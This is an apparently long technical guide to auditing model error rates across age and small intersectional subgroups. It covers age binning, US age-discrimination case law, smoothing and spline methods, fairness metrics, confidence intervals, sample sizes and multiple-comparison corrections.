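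Unbiased binning has a different purpose from FairGroups. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) bins a model's inputs, such as income, so that every bin has the same mix of demographic groups as the whole dataset, whereas an auditor bins age to compare the people in different bins.

### Why the same data exaggerates the gap

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% at every age, and an auditor tests it on five age bands of 100 people each. The observed rates will scatter around 10%. On average, the worst band will show between 13% and 14%, and the other four about 9%. If the auditor then draws the boundaries around the worst band, the report will show a gap of more than 4 points where none exists.

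The same thing happens when the gap is real. The search favours boundaries that happen to catch extra errors on one side, so the reported gap tends to be larger than the true one. The exaggeration gets worse with smaller samples and with more boundaries to try, as when an algorithm picks the best of a million sets of age bins.

A separate sample corrects this:

1. Split the people at random into two halves before looking at any results. If the data has several photographs of one person, keep them all in the same half.
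2. Search for boundaries in the first half only.
3. Fix those boundaries and calculate the error rates in the second half.
4. Report the second set of rates, even if the gap has shrunk or disappeared.

In the flat example, the band that looked worst in the first half has an expected error rate of 10% in the second, like every other band, because it only looked worst by chance, through which people happened to be in the first half. Splitting the data also leaves a smaller sample for measuring the gap. In the main example, that sample has about 100 people over 70, or about ten in each of the ten race-by-sex cells. An auditor with data on so few old people should probably set the boundaries in advance and use all the data to measure the error rates.

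Shilova and colleagues ran a version of this check on a different set of 26,906 faces, called FFHQ. With the six-group boundaries from CelebA, the score was 0.090 on FFHQ, compared with 0.092 on CelebA. Searching for new boundaries on FFHQ raised it only to 0.093. The boundaries therefore seem to reflect how the model behaves rather than chance in one dataset. But FFHQ has no "attractive" labels, so the check covers the model's decisions but not its errors. Chance also matters much less with tens of thousands of photographs than with the smaller samples in a typical audit.

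An auditor who splits German Credit applicants at age 25 by convention may report an exaggerated gap, even without having searched for a boundary. If whoever first chose 25 did so because it gave the biggest gap in the dataset's 1,000 applications, every later paper that measures the gap on the same applications repeats the exaggeration. Fresh data would fix this, but a new random split of the old data would not, because the original search had already used all of it.

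### Workers over 50 and a law that starts at 40

American courts have argued over nearly the same problem, but about layoffs rather than model errors. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Courts disagree about whether a group of workers over 50 can use it to claim disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral policy harms one group much more than another.

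The leading case is the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). In March 2009, the company, which made car glass, laid off about 100 salaried employees. It let the directors of individual units choose whom to lay off, without written guidelines. Several workers over 50 sued, arguing that the layoffs had disproportionately affected people their age. They said that comparing everyone over 40 with everyone under 40 hid this disparity because people in their forties had done well. The trial court ruled that the law didn't allow a claim for the over-fifties alone.

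The Third Circuit reversed that ruling. It held that the law forbids discrimination because of age, and that the line at 40 only determines whom the law protects. It relied on a 1996 case about a 56-year-old who lost his job to someone younger who was also old enough to be protected, in which the Supreme Court called the replacement's protected status "utterly irrelevant". The Third Circuit added that a mandatory cut at 40 would harm the oldest workers most, because their results would be averaged with those of the largest number of younger people.

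Averaging can also make an unharmed group look harmed. The court noted in a footnote that a policy that harms only people over 65 can produce a disparity for everyone over 40, making it look as if 40-year-olds were harmed. In the invented example, the 6.3% error rate for people aged 40 and over likewise suggests a problem for people in their forties, whose real rate is 3%.

Three other federal appeals courts had ruled the opposite way: the Second Circuit in 1989, the Sixth in a non-precedential opinion in 1991, and the Eighth in 1999. The Second Circuit worried that any plaintiff could set the lower boundary at their own age and claim that everyone above it had suffered. The Eighth thought employers would have to equalise layoffs across a practically infinite number of age groups, and might start considering age to do so.

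The Second Circuit's concern is valid, and statisticians would recognise it as the problem of choosing boundaries from the data. The Third Circuit answered that judges can reject bad statistics without banning the whole type of claim. A court can check whether the result holds with several sets of boundaries, and whether there is a reason for the boundaries that doesn't depend on the data. It can also prefer statistical models that don't need boundaries. The Third Circuit also ruled out groups with an upper age limit, such as 50 to 55, because the law protects older people from being treated worse than younger ones. An auditor has no reason to follow that restriction, since a model can easily do worst on people in the middle of the age range.

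The workers' statistical expert had compared employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 with younger ones. The company's expert objected that testing five age groups called for a stricter standard of significance, which the results no longer met. The workers' expert replied that he had tested only four groups, chosen in logical steps, and had found an effect in nearly all of them, which he likened to repeating a study on different samples. That comparison overstates the strength of the evidence, because everyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so the tests share many of the same people and would be expected to agree. The Third Circuit held that the trial court had been too quick to exclude the evidence and sent the question back without deciding which expert was right.

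The Seventh Circuit agreed with the Third in 2018, and a trial court in California followed both in 2023. The Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss and to Strike Claims* describes the California case, which concerns the layoffs at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. The 63-year-old plaintiff gave figures for two age cutoffs.

| Cut at | Older employees laid off | Younger employees laid off | Difference in standard deviations |
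|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 149 of 248 (60%) | 54% | 1.936 |
| 60 | 24 of 33 (73%) | 54% | 2.154 |

Researchers commonly use about 1.96 standard deviations as the threshold for statistical significance, so the cut at 50 just misses it and the cut at 60 passes. But the result at 60 depends on very few people. If one of the 24 had kept their job and a younger colleague had lost theirs instead, the difference would have been about 1.8 standard deviations. The two cuts are more informative together than either is alone, because they suggest that the layoff rate rose with age and also show that the evidence is borderline.

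Duane Morris (2024), a law firm's review of discrimination cases, reports that the court considered both sets of figures sufficient for that early stage. The court hasn't found that Twitter, now called X, discriminated against anyone, and the company denies doing so. Claims Journal's *U.S. Judge Says X Must Face Class Action Age Bias Claims* (2024) reports that the judge later let the plaintiff's lawyers notify other former employees so they could join the case.

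The Twitter case also shows the weakness of using a legal age as the only boundary. New York's law protects workers aged 18 and over. If the only permitted comparison were between protected and unprotected people, a company whose employees are all adults would have no unprotected employees to compare, and no statistics could prove a disparate impact. A New York court had accepted that conclusion in 2002, but the California court let the New York claim go ahead.

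The same federal law is now at issue in a case against Workday, which makes hiring software. HR Dive reports that a court gave preliminary approval in 2025 to a nationwide group claim of age discrimination against the company. Workday argues that the law's protection against disparate impact doesn't cover job applicants. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a wider dispute over disparate impact is on its way to the Supreme Court and could affect employment law. Until the courts settle these questions, an American employer that audits its software only at the age-40 cutoff risks missing a disparity that workers in some states could sue over.

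### A procedure for age bins

1. **Fix the main boundaries before running the model**, and write down the reason for each one. State which bin a person on the boundary belongs to. NIST's "20 to 35" group, for example, excludes people aged exactly 20 and includes people aged 35.
2. **Choose at least two alternative sets of boundaries at the same time.** One could use the legally relevant age, and another could shift every boundary by five years. Report the results for all of them, including the ones that make the gap look small or large.
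3. **Count the people in each bin, and in each cell after crossing age with the other attributes.** Merge bins that are too small by the same counts-only rule as other categories. Leave the oldest group separate if it is large enough, even if it's much smaller than the rest.
4. **Publish the number of people and the number of errors in the narrowest bins**, as well as the rates, so that a reader can work out the result for any wider bin. If very small counts could identify people, merge only as far as privacy requires.
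5. **Compare the age mix before comparing races or sexes within a bin.** If the mixes differ, split the bin or give both groups the same age weights.
6. **If an algorithm chose the boundaries, report the gap from people it didn't use**, and label the boundaries as exploratory.

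## Measuring error across age without bins

An auditor who has exact ages can estimate the error rate at each age, and form bins afterwards if someone needs them. Statisticians have long urged medical researchers to work this way, and their reasons apply to audits too.

### What a cut costs

*Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) examines the practice of splitting a measurement into two groups. If the measurement follows a bell curve, splitting it at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of the data. Splitting also creates a false jump at the cutoff. A cutoff at age 65, for example, gives people aged 64 and 66 different error rates but gives people aged 66 and 90 the same one.

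Dividing age into more groups loses less information. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Ten-year bands are therefore much less of a problem than splitting age at a single point.

Coarse groups also adjust poorly for differences between the people being compared. Royston and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a liver disease drug in 207 patients, where the treated and placebo groups differed by chance in bilirubin, a blood measurement that strongly predicts death. Without adjustment, the treated group's death rate was 0.83 times the placebo group's. This ratio fell to 0.76 after adjusting for bilirubin split at the median, 0.67 with four groups, and about 0.6 with eight groups or a smooth curve. Wide age bins can leave a false racial gap in an audit for the same reason. *Spurious interaction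 as a result of categorization* describes how grouping can also create a false interaction, so sex might seem to matter more among old people when it doesn't.

Royston and colleagues also searched the trial data for the best place to cut age. The best cut was 65, but 52 did nearly as well. They then randomly split the patients in half 50 times and searched each half. In 41 of the splits, one half gave a cut near 52 and the other a cut near 65, so a 60-year-old would count as old in one half and young in the other.

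Researchers still often bin continuous variables. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression* reviewed 118 studies and found that 67 had binned at least one continuous variable, 56 of them without giving a reason. Bins assume that the error rate is flat inside each interval and jumps at the boundary, which is harder to believe than a smooth curve. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* calls it incorrect to think of bins as free of assumptions, as some analysts do.

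### A moving window

The simplest alternative needs no statistical model. For each age, the auditor takes everyone within five years of it, divides the number of errors by the number of people, and calculates a confidence interval. Plotting the results for every age from 18 up gives a curve.

Suppose 600 people are within five years of age 50 and the model gets 30 of them wrong. The error rate at 50 is then 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 7%. If only 20 people are within five years of 85 and the model gets five of them wrong, the error rate at 85 is 25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%.

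Estimates at the oldest ages are also biased. If nobody in the data is over 90, the window at 90 contains only people aged 85 to 90. Suppose the true error rate rises by one percentage point with each year of age. The average age in that window is about 87.5, so the estimate is about 2.5 points too low, and lower still if the window has more 85-year-olds than 90-year-olds. A narrower window reduces the bias but leaves even fewer people. The plot should stop, or at least turn grey, where the window becomes one-sided or nearly empty.

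Neighbouring windows also share most of their people. The windows at 60 and 61 have ten of their eleven years of age in common, so a bump in the error rate from 58 to 64 may come from one chance cluster of errors.

A window with hard edges still has a small version of the boundary problem, because a person counts fully at five years' distance and not at all at six. Kernel smoothing replaces the edges with weights that shrink with distance:

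error rate at age a = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about person i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is larger the closer that person's age is to a. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, compared bins with kernel smoothing as ways to estimate how much a model's average output varies with a continuous attribute. With a thousand times more data, their bound on the squared error shrinks by a factor of 100 for bins and about 250 for smoothing. Those rates assume a smooth curve and the best window width for each sample size, and they describe large samples, so they promise little to an auditor with 20 people over 80.

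### A fitted error curve

Logistic regression makes better use of sparse data and allows direct comparisons between groups. It predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no event, which here is "the model erred". The equation for group g is

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_g(age).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The function s_g is a separate smooth curve for each sex or race. Harrell (2004) recommends a restricted cubic spline, which joins cubic curves smoothly at chosen ages called knots and continues as a straight line beyond the outermost knots. The spline assumes only that the relationship is smooth, and it allows ordinary confidence limits.

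1. **Make a table with one row per person**, giving age, sex or race, and whether the model was wrong. To study false positives, keep only the true "no" cases. For false negatives, keep only the true "yes" cases.
2. **Choose the knots before looking at the errors.** Three to five are usually enough.
3. **Fit a separate curve for each group.** A model that simply adds a term for sex to a shared age curve forces the two curves to run parallel on the log-odds scale, so it can't show that women's odds of error rise faster than men's.
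4. **Convert the fitted values back to error rates** with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and plot them with their confidence intervals. The spline's coefficients mean little on their own.
5. **Lay the moving-window rates over the curves.** If they disagree where there are plenty of people, the curve is too stiff.

If people have several photographs each, ordinary confidence intervals will be too narrow. The auditor can instead draw people at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's photographs together, refit the curve, and repeat this many times to see how much the curve varies.

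An invented fit for women might give these values.

| Age | Fitted error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| 61 | 7.6% | 5.7% to 10.0% |
| 66 | 10.0% | 7.5% to 13.3% |
| 72 | 13.7% | 10.0% to 18.6% |
| 80 | 20.5% | 12.9% to 30.9% |

The curve reaches 10% at age 66, so the auditor can write "error passes 10% at age 66 for women". In the table, the upper limit reaches 10% at 61 and the lower limit at 72, so the crossing could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 72. The auditor should report that range too.

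Crossing ages are easy to understand but bad for comparing groups, because a small difference in error can produce a large difference in crossing age. Suppose error rises by only 0.1 percentage points a year, and at 66 it is 10% for women and 9.5% for men. Men's error then reaches 10% five years later than women's, although the two differ by only half a percentage point. It is better to compare the curves at a few ages chosen in advance and report the gap at each age with an interval.

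*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* applied a simpler version, with a straight line in place of the spline, to models that read chest X-rays. It reports differences in performance of around 11% to 22% per decade of life. These must be changes in odds, since the coefficients were 0.01 to 0.02 per year and e^(10 × 0.02) is 1.22. A 22% increase in odds would raise a false positive rate of 10% to about 12%, not 32%.

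A spline is least reliable at the ends of its range. In the liver data, the spline for bilirubin showed the risk of death falling at very high values, which Royston and colleagues considered biologically implausible. A fitted curve alone doesn't show where it is unreliable, so readers also need uncertainty intervals and a count of people by age. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, the main test set had 13 people over 50, nine with diabetes and four without. The model correctly classified one of the four as not having diabetes. A curve fitted to those data would reveal little about false positives at age 70, although methods that share information between subgroups can sometimes help when a group is small.

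### Reducing the curve to one number

Auditors who have to rank many models and developers who need a quantity to reduce during training want a single number for how strongly a model's output or error depends on age.

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, proposed the **maximal correlation coefficient**, also known as the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient or HGR. Ordinary correlation, ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it can be zero when error is high at both ends of life and low in the middle. The maximal coefficient allows any transformation of both quantities and takes the highest correlation that results:

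HGR(A, Y) = max ρ(f(A), g(Y)) over all functions f and g,

where A is age and Y is the model's output or error. It is 0 only if the two are independent, and its maximum is 1.

**Generalized demographic parity**, from Jiang and colleagues, stays closer to the curve. Let m(a) be the average output at age a, and m̄ the average for everyone. The measure is the average distance between them, counting each age by how many people have it:

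GDP = E|m(A) − m̄|.

Jiang and colleagues defined generalized demographic parity (GDP) for predictions, not errors, so even a perfectly accurate model can get a poor score. *FairReweighing* (2025) raises the same objection to demographic parity in general, and instead measures how much predictions depend on age among people with the same true outcome. An auditor can use the GDP formula to measure error by letting m(a) be the error rate at age a.

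Suppose a third of the people are young, a third middle-aged and a third old, with error rates of 4%, 4% and 16%. The average rate is 8%, and the distances from it are 4, 4 and 8 percentage points, which average to a GDP of 5.3 points. Because each error is either 0 or 1, the best f is the error curve itself and g makes no difference. HGR is the standard deviation of the curve divided by √(m̄(1 − m̄)), which here is 0.057 / 0.271, or 0.21.

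If the young had the 16% error rate and the old had the 4%, both numbers would stay the same. They show that error varies with age, but not at which ages it is higher. Shilova and colleagues criticize HGR and similar measures for this. An HGR of 0.21 also sounds modest for a model that is wrong four times as often about one third of the population.

GDP gives small groups little weight. With only two groups, it equals 2π(1 − π) times the gap between them, where π is one group's share of the population. If 2% of people are over 70 and their error rate is 20 points higher than everyone else's, GDP is only 0.8 points.

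*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) lists three faults of HGR. It can respond to changes in the spread of a model's outputs even when the average is the same at every age. It also ignores scale, so a lender who halves every difference between its credit scores gets the same HGR. The most serious fault for an audit is that it overfits. If everyone in the sample has a different age, as can happen when age is measured in days, some f will match the outputs perfectly and HGR will be 1 even if age has no effect. Software avoids this by limiting how flexible f and g can be, but then the result depends on the settings. The paper's own measure requires the user to choose the shape of f. If f is a straight line, the measure is its slope, such as 0.2 percentage points of error per year of age, which is easy to interpret.

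Chance can inflate GDP too. With five age bands of 100 people each and a true error rate of 10% in every band, the estimate averages about 2 percentage points when it should be zero. Randomly shuffling the ages among the people and recalculating GDP a few hundred times shows how large the estimate gets by chance.

### Fair Forests and later work

A decision tree sorts people by asking one question after another, and normally picks the question that best separates the outcomes. The fair version in *Fair Forests* subtracts how well the question also separates people by age, treated either as two groups or as a number. To check the result at every age, the paper introduced a measure called maximum discrimination, the largest gap in average prediction between people below and above any cut t:

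MaxD = max over t of |average prediction below t − average prediction at or above t|.

The single trees, trained on the German Credit data, gave these results.

| Age protected as | Accuracy | Gap at 25 | Largest gap at any cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, cut at 25 | 69.9% | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| A number | 69.6% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The paper's explanation is that when only the cut at 25 is protected, the tree can still discriminate at nearby ages, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30. The logic is sound, but the explanation is untested because the paper doesn't report the age where the gap was largest.

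The gaps are also tiny, but a model can achieve that by approving everyone. In German Credit, where 70% of applicants are good risks, such a model would have 70% accuracy, no gap at any age and identical predictions for similar people. The paper's fair random forests had exactly these results, and its single trees probably approved nearly everyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that make useful distinctions between applicants.

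Later methods work with neural networks and let the developer choose how to balance accuracy and fairness. Mary and colleagues added a penalty based on HGR to training, and Jiang and colleagues used GDP. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that penalising every kind of dependence can reduce accuracy even when average predictions are already equal. They penalise the variance of m(A) instead, and estimate m with a second neural network. Their method balanced accuracy against this variance at least as well as existing methods did, on 21 partly synthetic datasets and on real crime data with ten continuous demographic attributes. The kernel version of GDP can't handle ten attributes, because a grid with 18 values for each would need 3.6 trillion points.

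All of these penalties act on predictions rather than errors, so the auditor has to draw the error curve again after training.

### When bins are still needed

Age groups are still needed for some purposes, because courts compare groups, public tables have a row for each group, and most algorithms that search for bad subgroups work through combinations of categories. Some performance measures also can't be calculated for a single person, so they can't be regressed on age in the usual way. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of predicting deaths in intensive care, reports the probability that its model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. This was 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 and over. Calculating it requires a group that includes both patients who died and patients who survived.

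Royston and colleagues accept categories for decisions but want them at the last step, after a continuous analysis. For an audit, that means cutting where the error curve says the risk changes:

1. Write down the error rates that matter for the system, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, before fitting anything.
2. Fit the curve on a random half of the people, using everyone together, so that women and men end up with the same bins.
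3. Cut at the ages where the curve crosses those rates, and round to the nearest five years. If the curve for everyone looked like the invented one for women, it would cross at about 54, 66 and 80, giving cuts at 55, 65 and 80.
4. Measure each bin's error rate on the other half.

The last step matters because these boundaries, like those of FairGroups, are chosen using the errors. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, called this dependence on the data the serious problem with such methods, and preferred rules that can be applied without looking at the results. If there are too few old people to split, the auditor can print the curve beside a table of fixed ten-year bands.

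## Estimating error in small subgroups

After choosing the categories and age bins, an auditor counts the people in each subgroup and the errors the model made on them. In a small subgroup, the error rate from these counts can be far from the rate the model would have on thousands of similar people. The auditor needs to know how far off it could be before judging how well the model performs on that subgroup.

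### A confidence interval for one cell

IBM's gender classifier mislabelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women in the test by Buolamwini and Gebru, an error rate of 34.7%. A different 271 women would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, covers the true rate 95% of the time. The usual formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

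where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of people. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much p typically varies from sample to sample. Here it is √(0.347 × 0.653 / 271) = 0.029, so the margin is 5.7 percentage points and the interval runs from 29% to about 40%. An exact calculation gives roughly 29% to 41%. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice IBM's error rate of 12.1% for all faces.

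The formula fails for lighter-skinned men, where IBM's classifier made one error in about 385 faces. It gives an interval of −0.25% to 0.77%. The lower end is impossible because an error rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 385 faces would still contain at most one error about a tenth of the time, so the interval should include 1%.

The formula fails because it assumes that error counts from repeated samples would follow a symmetrical bell curve. When about one error is expected, most samples contain zero, one or two errors and a few contain more, but none can contain fewer than zero, so the curve is lopsided. When there are no errors, as for Microsoft's product on the same men, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the product is certain never to fail.

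The exact (Clopper–Pearson) method uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible error count. The upper limit is 1.4%, the true error rate at which one error or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.01%, the rate at which one error or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For a cell with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of people gives a quick estimate of the upper limit, which is about 0.8% for Microsoft.

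Exact intervals tend to be slightly too wide, but software calculates them instantly, so an auditor can use them for every cell. The table shows them for cells with an observed error rate of 10%.

| People | Errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.2% to 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% |

Quadrupling the number of people only narrows the interval by about half. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from which people happened to be sampled. It doesn't account for wrong labels or for differences between members of parliament and everybody else.

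### How many people a cell needs

An auditor who can still collect data should work out the sample size first. Suppose the model's true error rate is 5% in one group and 10% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% "power") with a test at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

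The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With error rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 = 431, and a slightly more exact version gives 435. The last column of the next table uses a stricter significance level, for an auditor who makes 50 such comparisons.

| True error rates | People per group, one comparison | People per group, 50 comparisons |
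|---|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | 8,160 | 17,750 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 | 950 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 310 |
| 5% and 25% | 50 | 110 |

*Gender Shades* had at least 271 people in each subgroup, which was enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points but not to reliably detect a gap of 5.

A subgroup needs fewer people if the auditor compares it with everyone else, because a very large comparison group adds almost no uncertainty. About 185 people are then enough to distinguish a 10% error rate from a 5% one. Comparing false negative rates takes far more people, because only the true "yes" cases count. If one person in ten is a true "yes", a subgroup needs 4,350 people to include 435 such cases.

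Filling 50 cells with 950 people each takes 47,500 people if the auditor can recruit for each cell separately. In a simple random sample, it would take about 95,000 people to get 950 in a cell that makes up 1% of the population. Recruiting extra people from rare cells takes far fewer people, but the auditor then has to weight the cells back to their true shares when calculating an overall error rate.

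To compare two groups, the auditor should calculate an interval for the difference between their error rates. People often treat two groups as equal because their separate intervals overlap, but this can be wrong. With 435 people in each group and observed error rates of 5% and 10%, the intervals are about 3% to 8% and 7% to 13%. They overlap, yet the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the error rates differ.

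### Gaps that chance creates

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% in all 50 cells, and an auditor tests 100 people in each. The worst cell will typically show an error rate of 10% or 11%, and the best will show 0% or 1%. The auditor will therefore measure a gap of about 10 points, although the true gap is zero. In about a quarter of such audits, at least one cell will have no errors, so the worst-to-best ratio will be undefined. With 1,000 people per cell, the measured gap would still be about 3 points.

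*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways to summarise the differences between groups in one number, including the worst-to-best gap, the worst-to-best ratio and the variance. All six exaggerate the differences on average. In simulations that spread about 5,000 people evenly over 5 to 150 groups, the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A developer who compares attributes may therefore think a model is less fair by language than by age only because there are 40 languages and 15 age groups.

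The variance is the easiest of the six to correct, because the size of the exaggeration is known. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average of the cells' squared standard errors.

The auditor estimates the last term from p(1 − p)/n in each cell and subtracts it. In the example with 50 equal cells, the observed variance and the correction both average 4.75 squared percentage points, so the corrected variance averages zero. If the cells instead had an observed variance of 16 (a standard deviation of 4 points) and an average squared standard error of 5, the corrected variance would be 11, or a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

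Lum and colleagues found that a confidence interval for the variance needs a further correction. The interval usually comes from the bootstrap, which here means repeatedly redrawing people at random within each cell. Each redraw adds random variation to that already in the original sample, so their "double-corrected" estimate subtracts nearly twice as much from each redraw. They tested how often a 95% interval contained the true variance, using 100 simulated groups of 10 to 90 people each.

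| | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Groups truly different | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained a model on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates across races and ages. Without the correction, the intervals for both race and age suggested a definite disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and fewer still had the high incomes that count towards a true positive rate, so this result doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally.

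The correction subtracts nothing for cells with one person, even though these cells are the noisiest in the table. Their error rate is always 0% or 100%, so p(1 − p)/n is zero. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain only one person. The auditor should drop or merge such cells before using the formula. The variance is also a single number for the whole table, so it can't show which cell has the problem.

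### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests each cell against everyone else to find the bad ones, and flags those with a p-value below 0.05, can flag good cells by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. With 50 equally good cells, this procedure produces 2.5 false alarms on average and has a 92% chance of producing at least one.

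The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 50 cells, each needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 50, the next with 0.05 / 49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

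The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged cells, usually to 5% or 10%. With 50 cells and a 5% limit, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k / 50. It flags the last cell whose p-value is at or below its threshold, along with all the cells before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.0021, 0.0035 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first cell, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, because 0.0035 is below 0.05 × 4 / 50 = 0.004.

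For an internal audit, Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice, because a false alarm leads to some follow-up testing, while a missed cell leaves people with a model that works poorly for them. Bonferroni or Holm suits a public claim about one named cell. With any of these methods, the number of tests has to include every comparison the auditor looked at, including alternative age bins left out of the report.

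Confidence intervals need the same care, since about one in twenty 95% intervals misses the true rate. For 50 cells, the Bonferroni correction gives 99.9% intervals. A large disparity is still clear with these wider intervals. For example, the 99.9% interval for IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women is about 26% to 45%.

### Borrowing from similar cells

Corrections prevent false alarms, but they don't improve a small cell's estimate. Partial pooling improves it by combining the cell's own data with data from other cells. It is a compromise between using only the cell's own data, which gives a noisy estimate, and giving every cell the overall rate, which ignores real differences.

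A simple Bayesian version assumes that the cells' true error rates scatter around an overall average. It estimates the amount of scatter from the data, then moves each observed rate towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between cells, and s² is the squared standard error of this cell's rate. A large cell has a small s², so w is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the cell's observed rate. Suppose the average error rate is 8%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and three cells each have an observed error rate of 25%.

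| People in the cell | Observed error rate | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 0.30 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.68 | 19.6% |
| 500 | 25% | 0.92 | 23.6% |

Moving the estimates for small cells towards the average brings most of them closer to the truth, because extreme rates in small cells are mostly due to chance. But if the model's true error rate in the cell of 20 people is 25%, the pooled estimate will average about 13%, and an auditor who investigates only estimates above 15% will usually miss the problem.

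Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, pool cells according to what they have in common. A cell of older Hispanic women can borrow from other older people, other Hispanic people and other women. Their regression predicts each cell's rate from its race, age and gender, from averages such as the number of recent hospital visits, and from a separate term for the cell itself. It minimises

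Σ (predicted rate − observed rate)² / s² + λ × (sum of the sizes of all coefficients).

The first part rewards predictions that fit the observed rates, and gives large cells more weight. The second part penalises every term the model uses. If λ is zero, each cell's own term lets the regression reproduce the observed rates exactly, and if λ is very large, every cell gets the same rate. The method chooses λ by testing how well the regression predicts held-out data at different values.

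Herlihy and colleagues tested this on American hospital records of patients with diabetes. They trained a model to predict readmission within 30 days and crossed four racial groups, four age groups and two genders to make 32 cells. A sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Eight cells had fewer than ten people. The full data had nearly 74,000 admissions, so they could draw 20 samples of 5,000 and compare each estimate with the rate in the full data.

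Structured regression and simpler forms of pooling were much more accurate than estimating each cell separately, especially in cells of 25 people or fewer. Structured regression tended to do best in those cells, and simple pooling like that in the formula above did slightly better in larger ones. Model-based metrics, an earlier Bayesian method, was less accurate, and its narrow intervals missed the true value too often.

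The intervals from structured regression were reliable but at most 20% narrower than those from separate estimates. Interval width shrinks with the square root of sample size, so a 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 56% more people, or nine or ten Hispanic women over 80 instead of six. For false negative rates, the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between cells, which they attribute to small samples rather than to equal performance.

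Their accuracy figures are also averages over many cells, and a method can do well on average while badly underestimating the error in one unusual cell. Structured regression is most likely to do this when the error for a combination is much higher than you would expect from its race, age and gender separately, which is the pattern an intersectional audit is meant to find. The cell's own term could capture this, but with six people in the cell, it improves the fit too little to outweigh the penalty.

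An auditor can use pooled estimates to rank cells and decide where to collect more data, but shouldn't conclude that a cell's error rate is acceptable from a pooled estimate alone. Printing the raw counts beside the pooled estimate lets readers see where the raw and pooled rates differ. If the raw error rate is 50% and the pooled rate is 14%, the best response is to test more people from that cell.

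### Different tests for large and small cells

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) keep each cell separate and choose the test based on the cell's size. They mostly study gaps in favourable decisions, but also apply the method to the equal opportunity gap, which reflects false negatives.

The method uses a Wald test only when there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group. This test divides the gap between the group and everyone else by its standard error and assumes a bell curve. For smaller groups, the method uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the observed counts. It draws thousands of plausible rates for the group and for everyone else and calculates the gap each time. If the middle 95% of those gaps excludes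 zero, the test flags the group.

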